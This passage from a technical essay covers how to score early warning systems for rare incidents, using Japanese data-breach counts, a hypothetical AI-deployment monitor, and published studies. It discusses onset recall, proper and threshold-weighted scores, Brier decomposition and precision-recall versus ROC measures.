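Breaches of personal data in Japan rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), many are thought to involve AI tools that find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. For the country as a whole this was an escalation, not an onset, because breaches had already been occurring every month. The monthly counts below come from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), in which Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, summarizes reports of unauthorized access.

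| Reports in 2026 | April | May | June | July | Aug. | Sept. | Oct. 1–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 166 | 163 | 185 | 212 | 235 | 303 | 830 |
| **Over 100,000 people affected** | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 17 | 45 |

October looks like the obvious turning point, but several reasonable rules give other dates:

| An escalation is the first month with ... | Date |
|---|---|
| 50% more reports than last fiscal year's monthly average | April |
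| more than 200 reports | July |
| 50% more reports than the month before | October |
| twice the average of the previous three months | October |
| twice that average, counting only breaches that affected over 100,000 people | August |

If a forecaster had warned on August 1 of an escalation within three months, the warning would have been a hit with two months' notice under either of the October rules, but too late under the rules that give April or July. The August date is the most interesting of the five because large breaches rose two months before the total did, but they rose only from about five a month to 15. These counts are also likely to grow, because the number of people affected was still unknown for 197 of the October reports.

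The change is also hard to date within October. A 50% increase over September would be 455 reports. If October's reports arrived at an even pace, the count passed 455 on about October 9, but an evaluator who works with whole months would date the escalation to October 31. The commission published an alert about large leaks, *大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について* (2026), on October 7. Measured against October 31, that alert would have a lead time of 24 days, although the commission was responding to leaks that had already happened.

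An outside forecaster could not have applied these rules on October 1 either. *Double Trouble* reports that the commission had never released preliminary figures before, so the September count was not yet public.

The counts also depend on what makes two breaches separate events. When a contractor loses a client's data, both may report the loss, and the commission's total then counts it twice. An attack on a shared service can produce many more reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that attackers breached KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, on November 13, exposing data from about 2,200 companies. A system that failed to foresee that attack could have some 2,200 misses in a single day if each affected company is a separate event, but only one if the whole attack is a single event.

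## Measuring how many onsets a system catches

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as an onset, they can start scoring by counting the hits, misses and false alarms in the at-risk set.

*Onset recall* is the share of onsets that the system warned of in time. The monitor in the running example flagged 57 of the 95 onsets, so its onset recall is 60%. *Onset precision* is the share of warnings about quiet deployments that are followed by an onset, here 57 of 257, or 22%. The monitor's 200 false alarms over 50 weeks come to four *false alarms per week*. *Lift* is onset precision divided by the base rate of onsets. Since 1% of quiet weeks have an onset, the lift is 22.

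| Forecast | Onset recall | Onset precision | False alarms per week | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0% | no warnings | 0 | no warnings |
| 257 random flags | 2.7% | 1% | 5 | 1 |
| Monitor | 60% | 22% | 4 | 22 |
| Always warn | 100% | 1% | 188 | 1 |

Persistence beat the monitor on accuracy and on Gilbert's measure, but here it has nothing to show.

Two standard terms, the false alarm *ratio* and the false alarm *rate*, are easy to confuse. JWGFVR defines the ratio as the share of warnings that prove false, which is 78% for the monitor. The rate is the share of event-free cases in which the system warned, which is 200 of 9,405, or 2.1%. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 2% false alarm rate for a system whose warnings are mostly false.

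Onset precision also depends on how many onsets the evaluator includes in the test. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated measles counts for 100 populations heading towards an epidemic and 100 that were not, and checked whether statistics such as a rising variance could trigger an alert beforehand. They averaged the share of emerging epidemics that triggered an alert and the share of non-epidemic series that did not. This is a fair way to compare alert rules, but in real surveillance, half of all places are rarely heading towards an epidemic. In a test on 95 weeks with an onset and 95 without, the monitor would raise about two false alarms and its precision would be 97%.

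Lift only partly corrects for the base rate, because it cannot exceed one divided by the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the maximum lift is 100. Dhodapkar and Pishori's agent monitor was right in 90% of its warnings, but its lift was only 1.7 because 38 of its 72 test runs contained a violation. A perfect monitor would have reached 1.9 on those runs.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The main objection to onset recall is that it counts only cases in which an onset happened, so a system can score 100% by warning every week. Researchers have similarly neglected false alarms when testing warning signs of ecological collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) complained in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that their field had tested such signs mainly on systems already known to be approaching a collapse, and so had largely overlooked false positives.

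*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same habit in public life, where people check forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. (Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.) A seismologist who had issued an alarm every week would have been safe from that charge, but the alarms would have been useless. Honest forecasts of rare disasters will usually look bad when people check them this way, which is the dilemma for forecasters.

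Probability forecasts do not escape the problem. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose that a forecaster believes an onset has probability *q* and reports the probability *x*. Over all cases, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The right-hand side is lowest when *x* = *q*, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes. If the evaluator keeps only the cases with an onset, the second term on the left disappears, leaving *q*(1 − *x*)², which is lowest at *x* = 1 whatever the forecaster believes.

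In the running example, a forecaster who gives every quiet deployment the average chance of an onset, which is 1%, gets a Brier score of 0.98 on the 95 onsets. A forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect 0 on those onsets. Over all 9,500 cases, the first forecaster scores 0.0099 and the second scores 0.99.

Giving onsets extra weight, instead of discarding the other cases, causes a milder version of the same problem. If each onset counts ten times as much as any other case, a forecaster who believes the chance of an onset is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 9%.

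Lerch and colleagues state the general rule, which also covers outcomes that vary in size. Let *g* be the probability density that the forecaster believes in, and let the evaluator multiply a proper score by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome *y*. The expected score is then an average over outcomes weighted by *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*), just as if the outcomes came from the density

*f*(*y*) = *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) / ∫ *w*(*z*)*g*(*z*) d*z*

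Because the original score is proper, a forecaster who believes *g* does best under the weighted score by reporting *f* instead, so the weighted score is not proper. If the weight is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest, *f* is the distribution of outcomes given that an extreme one happens.

Their simulation shows how far this can distort a ranking. Each of 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a predictable signal and noise, and the noise made up two-thirds of the variance. One forecaster knew the signal, and a second knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third, the "extremist", knew the signal but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table gives mean scores, and lower is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

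| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Knows only the long run | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best on the extreme ones. This reversal disappeared when Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough relative to the noise, and the honest forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. That result may not apply to AI incidents, where nobody has yet shown that the signal is strong.

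The same thing happened with real forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. For growth in the current quarter, a model with coefficients and volatility that changed over time scored better than a simpler model with fixed ones, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the record, the simpler model scored slightly better, with 0.654 against 0.659. For forecasts four quarters ahead, its advantage grew, with 0.870 against 0.970. On the quarters of highest inflation, all four models they tested even appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

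### Reporting recall with its false alarms

The simplest remedy is to always report false alarms alongside onset recall. JWGFVR gives the same advice for hit rates in weather forecasting. Reporting both is enough to expose a system that always warns, since no safety team would accept 188 false alarms a week. Event-only scores can still be useful as a description. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, reports one alongside proper scores computed over every case.

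But two figures may not produce a ranking. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared a physics-based weather model, HRES, with three AI models on record-breaking weather in 2022. These are the results for HRES and one of the AI models, Aurora, converted from their miss rates and false alarm ratios:

| Type of record | HRES recall | HRES precision | Aurora recall | Aurora precision |
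|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 53% | 35% | 27% | 71% |
| Cold | 51% | 54% | 35% | 78% |
| Wind | 38% | 38% | 10% | 64% |

Of the two weather models, HRES catches more records and Aurora raises fewer false alarms. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was broken. Yet they found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted one. An evaluator who looked only at recall would have mistaken HRES's greater tendency to predict extremes for better information about them.

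Comparing systems at the same number of warnings removes much of this difference. The monitor issues about five flags a week, so a team with time for five inspections would do better with another system that also issued five but caught 70% of the onsets. If the two systems issue different numbers of warnings, the choice depends on how serious misses and false alarms are, or on a measure such as average precision that covers every warning level.

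### Splitting cases by what forecasters could know

A second reply also focuses on difficult cases but, as with the at-risk set, selects them using information available at the time of the forecast. By the same algebra, a weight that depends on the deployment's state at that time is a fixed number. It multiplies the expected score for every possible report by the same amount, so the honest report is still the best one. An evaluator can therefore restrict the Brier score to quiet deployments, or to those with no incident in the past year, and it remains proper.

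Cases can also be selected by the *forecasts*, which likewise exist before the outcome. Lerch and colleagues consider this sound for checking calibration, for instance by asking how often an onset followed forecasts of 20%, but it is less safe for choosing between rival systems. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, gives the example of an agency testing whether system B is better than the cheaper system A at forecasting at least 20 mm of rain in an hour. If the agency scores only hours for which either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's developers can add favourable hours to the test by making B forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect it to beat A. If only A's forecasts decide which hours count, B's developers have no reason to distort its forecasts, but A's developers can avoid the comparison altogether by never letting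 A forecast more than 19.9 mm.

Selection is therefore safest when based on a fact that neither forecaster controls, such as the deployment's task type or the time since its last incident.

Evaluators can also select by outcome unintentionally. Suppose a system forecasts whether each deployment will have an onset by the end of December, and someone scores the settled forecasts in June. An onset in March settles a forecast immediately, but the forecast for a deployment with no onset stays open until the end of December, so the June sample contains only onsets. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) treats the forecaster's dilemma and a related problem with unscheduled events as having the same structure, because in both, the evaluation gives some outcomes more weight than others. Evaluators can avoid the problem in the yearly forecasts by waiting until every forecast in the batch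 has run its full term before scoring any of them.

### Threshold-weighted scores

Evaluators may still want to give serious incidents more weight than trivial ones. *Threshold-weighted* scores do this by attaching the weight to the thresholds in the forecast instead of to the outcome. Lerch and colleagues discuss a version proposed by Gneiting and Ranjan in 2011:

twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

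Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the observed outcome *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The squared bracket is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome exceed *z*?", and the integral adds up these scores, with more weight on the thresholds that matter.

For example, an evaluator might set the weight to 1 for leaks of more than 1,000 records and 0 for smaller ones. At the threshold of 2,000 records, a forecast that gave a 30% chance of a larger leak adds 0.49 to the score if one happens and 0.09 if none does. The score therefore still penalizes false alarms and remains proper. In the simulation, a weight on the top 5% of outcomes restored the correct ranking, with the forecaster who knew the signal scoring 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. In the US growth data, the more flexible model regained its lead in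 the current quarter, by 0.052 to 0.062.

*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS) as the most widely used score of its kind. It offers no advantage for a yes-or-no onset, because there is only one threshold to weight and the score reduces to the ordinary Brier score. Threshold weights help when incidents differ in size.

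Threshold-weighted scores can also favour systems that hardly ever warn. Biegert and colleagues used a threshold-weighted form of squared error, developed by Taggart, for forecasts that give a single number. If the forecast is two degrees below the record and the temperature is two degrees above it, the penalty for the miss is 4. If the two values are swapped, the penalty for the false alarm is 12. The AI model Pangu-Weather often beat HRES on this score at longer lead times, even though it missed 94% of cold records and 96% of wind records, while HRES missed 49% and 62%.

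Weighted scores can also mislead when the test period contains few or no extreme events. If every outcome lies below the thresholds that carry weight, the forecast with the smallest probability of an extreme gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution prone to extremes and compared two forecasts, one of which gave extremes too little probability. As they raised the threshold, their tests increasingly favored the worse one. A quiet year would help a no-change forecast in the same way, however carefully the evaluator had weighted the score. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were often no better than unweighted ones at telling good forecasts from bad, and they recommend scoring all the available cases.

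### Measures that do not shrink as events get rarer

Meteorologists have a further problem with rare events. As an evaluator raises the threshold from rain to heavy rain to a cloudburst, the usual scores drift towards zero or some other trivial value, even for a good forecasting system. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, proposed two measures that avoid this. The simpler one, the *extremal dependence index*, uses the hit rate *H* (recall) and the false alarm rate *F*:

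EDI = (log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*)

Random warnings score 0 and perfect ones score 1. For the monitor, with *H* = 0.60 and *F* = 0.021, the index is 0.77. The *symmetric* version, SEDI, adds terms for correct quiet forecasts and misses, so that it stays the same if "event" and "no event" trade places:

SEDI = [log *F* − log *H* − log(1 − *F*) + log(1 − *H*)] / [log *F* + log *H* + log(1 − *F*) + log(1 − *H*)]

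This gives the monitor a score of 0.80. Rainfall researchers still use SEDI. For example, *PARDIG* (2026) applies it to satellite estimates of rain up to 25 mm an hour.

Both indices measure how fast performance falls as events get rarer, so the indices themselves need not fall. If events and a system's random warnings both become ten times rarer, hits become a hundred times rarer. In six years of rain forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland, Ferro and Stephenson found that the indices settled near two-thirds for the heaviest rain. At that value, hits become only about 16 times rarer when events become ten times rarer. Recall still drops by more than a third, but far less than it would with random warnings.

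This interpretation holds only if the system forecasts as many events as occur. The monitor issued 257 warnings for 95 onsets, so an evaluator would first have to raise its warning threshold until it issued 95. Without that step, a system could get a perfect EDI of 1 by flagging every deployment-week except one quiet one. SEDI would be undefined for that system because it has no misses.

The indices use only *H* and *F*, so they do not depend on the base rate. This makes them useful for tracking one system through years in which incidents become more common, but they do not show what share of its warnings are false alarms. A system with 55% recall and a 5% false alarm rate has an EDI of 0.67 at any base rate. The share of its warnings that are right falls from 83% when events happen in 30% of cases to 10% when they happen in 1%.

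Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes a newer measure that also does not depend on the base rate, *H* / (α*F* + 1 − α), where the user picks α between 0 and 1 to set how much false alarms matter. This choice can change which system scores higher. The monitor beats a system that always warns if α is above about 0.41 and loses to it otherwise. Nikolopoulos justifies leaving out the base rate by arguing that in high-stakes fields a miss does more harm the rarer the event is. That may be true for a financial regulator whose reputation depends on never missing a bank failure, but it is hard to see why a leak of customer records would do more harm because leaks are rare.

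### How many onsets are enough

None of these measures is precise when there are few onsets. A system that catches 6 of 10 has a recall of 60%, the same as the monitor's, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If the system's true recall were at the lower limit, it would catch six or more of ten onsets only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, it would catch six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Catching 57 of 95 also gives a recall of 60%, but the interval narrows to 49% to 70%.

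The two vineyard models each caught five of eight disease events, which gives each a recall interval of 24% to 91%. JWGFVR says error bounds matter especially for rare events, but reporting recall as a percentage without them is still common.

Recall depends only on onsets, so adding quiet weeks does not narrow the interval. The company in the running example collected 95 onsets in 50 weeks because it followed 200 deployments. With 20 similar deployments, it would need almost ten years to collect as many. The extremal dependence indices have the same limitation, since their standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of events.

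Comparisons between systems can be weaker still. If a rival catches the same six onsets and two more, its recall is 80% against 60%, but those two onsets are the only evidence that it is better. If the systems were equally good, and each was equally likely to be the one to catch each of those two onsets, the same system would catch both half the time.

All these intervals assume that each onset is a separate test. Suppose six of the ten onsets came from one faulty model update that broke six deployments in the same week. The system caught all six because it had flagged the update, and it missed the other four, which had separate causes. Its onset recall is 60%, but it anticipated only one of the five causes, and the 95% interval for that proportion is about 1% to 72%. The attack on KARTE in Japan, which affected some 2,200 companies, would be an even more extreme case.

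The onsets in a group are usually only partly alike. A standard approximation from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent onsets by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of onsets in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the monitor's 95 onsets came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 32 independent onsets, and the interval for the monitor's recall would widen to roughly 43% to 77%.

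Onsets close together in time may also not be independent, because a system that has detected a wave of attacks is likely to catch several onsets in a row. Biegert and colleagues warn that their intervals treat scores from different places and times as independent, and would probably be wider otherwise. To account for this dependence, an evaluator can compute recall on many random selections of whole causes or months, instead of single onsets, and report how much recall varies.

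## Precision-recall measures compared with the Brier score

Onset recall and precision require yes-or-no warnings, but many early warning systems give each deployment a probability instead. Precision-recall measures use those probabilities only to rank the cases, so a system that halved all its probabilities would keep the same score. The Brier score depends on the size of the probabilities, so the system that scores better on a precision-recall measure can have the worse Brier score.

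### What the Brier score rewards

In symbols, the Brier score for *N* forecasts *p*ᵢ with outcomes *y*ᵢ is

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

When a system outputs only yes or no, its answers count as forecasts of 100% or 0%. Each wrong answer scores 1 and each right answer scores 0, so the Brier score equals the error rate. In the running example, persistence makes 190 errors in 10,000 deployment-weeks and scores 0.019. The monitor makes 333 and scores 0.0333.

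Forecasts that give probabilities get better Brier scores. The fixed-rates forecast, which gives quiet deployments a 1% chance of an incident and active ones 81%, scores 0.0171. If the monitor also gives calibrated probabilities, with 81% for active deployments, 22% for the quiet ones it flags and 0.4% for the other quiet ones, it scores 0.0159.

A system that catches 60% of the onsets has a Brier score only 7% better than one that catches none. Only 22% of its alarms are correct, so a well-calibrated forecast can't give the flagged weeks a higher probability than that. Over the whole record, its forecasts reduce the squared error on the 57 onsets it catches by about 21 points, but its 200 false alarms add back about 10, so the total falls from 171 to 159. Scoring only the 9,500 weeks in the at-risk set raises the improvement to just 13% (from 0.0099 to 0.0087).

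The meteorologist A. H. Murphy, who later reconstructed the Finley affair, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Group the cases by the probability they received, so that a share *w*ₖ of them received *p*ₖ, and let *q*ₖ be the frequency of the event in that group. The average squared error within the group is

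*q*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)² + (1 − *q*ₖ)*p*ₖ² = (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ)

Averaging over the groups, and writing *ȳ* for the overall base rate, gives

Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

The first sum is the *calibration error*, the gap between what the system forecast and what happened. The second is *resolution*, which measures how far the system separates high-risk groups from low-risk ones. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every system. A forecaster who gives every case the base rate gets a score equal to the uncertainty term, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

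In the running example, the uncertainty term is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the other parts are as follows:

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every deployment | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Persistence, yes or no | 0.0019 | 0.0304 | 0.0190 |
| Fixed transition rates | 0 | 0.0304 | 0.0171 |
| Monitor, calibrated | 0 | 0.0316 | 0.0159 |
| Monitor, yes or no | 0.0115 | 0.0257 | 0.0333 |

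Nearly all the resolution comes from knowing which deployments are already active. The fixed-rates forecast has a resolution of 0.0304, of which 0.0289 comes from the 500 active weeks. The monitor's advance warnings add only 0.0012.

The bottom row shows how overconfidence worsens the Brier score. Answering "yes" for a flagged deployment means forecasting a 100% chance when the true figure is 22%. It also puts flagged deployments in the same group as active ones, which lowers resolution. Even a forecast above about 44% for flagged weeks would make the monitor score worse than the fixed rates, and one above about 57% would make it score worse than yes-or-no persistence, although it would still catch the same 57 onsets.

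Averaging Brier scores over a mixture of common and rare events causes a related problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions at a 50% base rate and 50 at a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but no better than the base rate on the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who is no better than the base rate on the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others averages about 0.1, which appears better. An evaluator who pools rare catastrophes with everyday failures would therefore select the second forecaster.

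### How precision-recall and ROC curves work

Suppose that a system ranks ten quiet deployments by risk, and that the ones it ranks first, third and sixth have onsets. An evaluator can move the warning threshold down the list and record precision and recall each time the system catches another onset:

| Deployments flagged | Onsets caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 100% |
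| Top 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Top 6 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 50% |

The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall. *Average precision* approximates the area under this curve and is the mean of the precision values at the three onsets, here 0.72. In a large sample, a random ranking has an average precision of about the base rate.

The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against the false alarm rate instead. The area under it, the AUROC, is the share of pairs of one onset and one quiet case in which the onset ranks higher. In the list of ten, this is 17 of 21 pairs, or 0.81.

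AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false, because the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by a very large number of quiet cases. Suppose the monitor's developers add a lower "amber" warning level that catches 30 of the 38 onsets the monitor missed but also flags 924 more quiet weeks. The two levels together catch 87 of the 95 onsets with 1,094 false alarms, more than 12 for every hit. But 1,094 is only 11.6% of the 9,405 weeks without an onset, and the AUROC is 0.92.

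Average precision reflects those false alarms, but it does not deal with persistence. Its value depends on which cases the evaluator includes, as does that of AUROC:

| | All cases: fixed rates | All cases: monitor | At-risk set: fixed rates | At-risk set: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average precision** | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| **AUROC** | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The monitor here is the original one, without amber warnings. Where cases tie, the calculation multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that level. Over all cases, a forecast that cannot predict onsets gets an average precision of 0.67, because it ranks the active deployments first and most of them stay active. On the at-risk set, its average precision falls to the base rate.

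In *ViEWS2020*, Hegre, Bell and colleagues describe an update to VIEWS, an early warning system for political violence that combines many models. One of these learned to predict only the first month of serious fighting after two quiet years. It was the best at detecting new conflicts. Its overall area under the precision-recall curve was still low, because most conflict months belong to conflicts already under way.

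### HydraNet and VIEWS

von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, compared a neural network called HydraNet with VIEWS and a no-change forecast. HydraNet treats the history of violence as a stack of monthly maps, divided into squares about 55 km across, and learns how the patterns move and persist. It uses only past deaths, whereas VIEWS also uses data on protests, geography, economies and political institutions. The test covered the 36 months from January 2016 to December 2018 in Africa. These are the scores for state-based violence, in which at least one side is a government, and one-sided violence, which consists of attacks on civilians:

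| | No change | VIEWS | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State-based: average precision** | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| **State-based: AUROC** | 0.62 | 0.921 | 0.907 |
| **State-based: Brier score** | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| **One-sided: average precision** | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| **One-sided: AUROC** | 0.61 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| **One-sided: Brier score** | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

HydraNet has the best average precision and the worst Brier score for both kinds of violence. For state-based violence, its average precision is more than twice that of the no-change forecast, but its Brier score is about 29% worse. For violence between armed groups with no government involved, its average precision is almost three times that of VIEWS (0.134 against 0.047), but its Brier score is twice as high (0.004 against 0.002).

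von der Maase attributes the no-change forecast's competitive Brier score to "conservative forecasting". That may explain why it is hard to beat, but not why VIEWS beat it and HydraNet did not. Murphy's split suggests a better explanation. von der Maase puts the base rate at roughly 0.5% of squares per month. If that holds for state-based violence, a forecaster who gave every square a 0.5% chance would score about 0.005. HydraNet's 0.009 is worse, and since resolution cannot be negative, at least 0.004 of it must be calibration error. HydraNet ranks the squares well, so its resolution is above zero and its calibration error is larger still. This sits badly with the paper's closing claim of "calibrated uncertainty".

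The VIEWS figures come from the best-performing VIEWS models on record, so the average precision and the Brier score may belong to different models. But other results show that one system can improve on both measures. For state-based conflict by country, Hegre and colleagues' new combined model had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the previous one (0.864, up from 0.838) and a lower Brier score (0.075, down from 0.097). Both measures also improved for the other two kinds of violence.

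The old VIEWS model had the opposite weakness to HydraNet. Its average forecast was close to the actual frequency of conflict, but it rarely gave a country a probability above 75% or below 5%, so its forecasts for high-risk and low-risk countries overlapped. Hegre and colleagues improved the model mainly by moving the forecasts for these two groups further apart.

Average precision is also hard to compare across regions. When von der Maase added the Middle East to the test, HydraNet's average precision for state-based violence rose from 0.304 to 0.447, but the no-change forecast's average precision more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28. A reader who saw only HydraNet's scores could think the model had improved when the test had become easier.

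### What may have cost HydraNet its calibration

Three choices in HydraNet's development could have distorted its probabilities or allowed a distortion to go unnoticed. The most likely cause of distortion is its training loss, the penalty that a network learns to minimize. The usual penalty is −log *u*, where *u* is the probability given to what happened. For the yes-or-no forecasts, von der Maase used the *focal loss*, which multiplies that penalty by (1 − *u*)^γ. Cases the network already gets right then count for little and training concentrates on hard ones, which is appealing when nearly every square is quiet.

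In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two possible outcomes, it pulls probabilities towards 50%, so it overstates the chance of a rare event. By their formulas, with γ = 2, a common setting, a network that minimized the loss perfectly would report about 15% when the true chance was 1%, and 63% when it was 81%. The same distortion would raise the Brier score of the fixed-rates forecast in the running example from 0.0171 to about 0.038, twice that of persistence. The average precision would not change, because the ranking would stay the same.

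HydraNet's developer also selected map patches that contained deaths for training, especially early on. Training on too much conflict may make a network overpredict it. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested a blunter version of this practice on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients, rebalancing the training data until events and non-events were equally common. Across three rebalancing methods, AUROC fell by 0.01 or less, but Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. HydraNet's developer widened the sampling as training went on, so the effect on HydraNet may have been smaller.

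Von der Maase also tuned HydraNet mainly for average precision, which does not change when probabilities are distorted but their ranking stays the same. This choice alone probably did not cause the problem, because Hegre and colleagues also relied on the area under the precision-recall curve when choosing and tuning models. However, they used data from 2013 to 2015 to calibrate their probabilities before testing on later years, while von der Maase used the same three years to choose settings such as the loss function and training length. Retraining HydraNet with an ordinary log loss would show how much the focal loss contributed to the problem.

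Recalibration might repair much of the damage without retraining. An evaluator takes forecasts for an earlier period, finds how often violence followed each level of forecast, and uses the result to correct later forecasts. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve, and *isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never goes down. Both keep cases in the same order, except that isotonic regression can create ties. For the focal loss, Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derived an exact correction that needs no extra data. It works only if the network nearly minimizes the loss, and it made calibration worse on one set of images, where the networks had probably overfitted.

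Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested recalibration on models trained with artificially added examples of the rarer outcome. Platt scaling reduced the average gap between forecast and observed frequencies from 0.061 to 0.021. Liu describes the loss in ranking performance as negligible, since AUROC was only 0.002 below that of a model trained on the original data. But AUROC was 0.019 lower than for the same models before recalibration, partly because the procedure set aside 30% of the training data. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the overestimated risks.

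If the 0.5% base rate is right, perfect recalibration would bring HydraNet's Brier score for state-based violence below about 0.005. HydraNet would then beat VIEWS, which scored 0.0046 before rounding, only if its resolution were high enough. The recalibration should probably differ by forecast horizon, because HydraNet's Brier score worsened sharply after the first year. It would also have to hold in later years, when conflict may be more or less common.

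### The dispute over precision-recall

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) is an influential argument for using precision-recall when events are rare. The paper tests a simulated classifier on 1,000 positive cases, first with 1,000 negative cases and then with 10,000. At one threshold, the classifier found 500 positives in both tests, but its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600. The ROC curve stayed the same, while precision at that threshold fell from about 76% to 24%.

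Five programs that search for genes of a certain kind were then retested on a worm genome with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054. Another program had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. A biologist who could test only the top candidates would have reason to prefer the second program, though even its top candidates would include many false positives.

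McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason for choosing between the two areas. They write both as averages over thresholds *t*, each set at the score of a case in which the event happened:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(no event) × E[FPR(*t*) / P(score > *t*)]

FPR is the false alarm rate, and P(score > *t*) is the share of all cases above the threshold. Dividing by that share makes a false alarm near the top of the ranking count much more than one lower down. The base rate does not change which mistakes count most.

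In the list of ten deployments, swapping the second and third so that the onset comes first raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. Swapping the fifth and sixth instead raises it by the same amount. But average precision rises from 0.72 to 0.83 with the first swap and only to 0.76 with the second swap.

McDermott and colleagues also proved that, if events are rare enough in one group and the system is calibrated there, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will involve only the other group. They then simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the best of 15 random reshufflings of the ranking. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group but worsened it within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates.

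This is a serious objection for early warning, because recent trouble divides deployments into just such groups. Suppose that the monitor's original flags mostly mark deployments with a recent incident. Its developers could add the amber warnings, which catch 30 onsets elsewhere. Or they could sort the 257 original flags better, so that 50 of the 57 onsets fall in the top 128. On the at-risk set, the results would be:

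| | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Original monitor** | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| **With amber warnings** | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| **With original flags sorted** | 0.23 | 0.79 |

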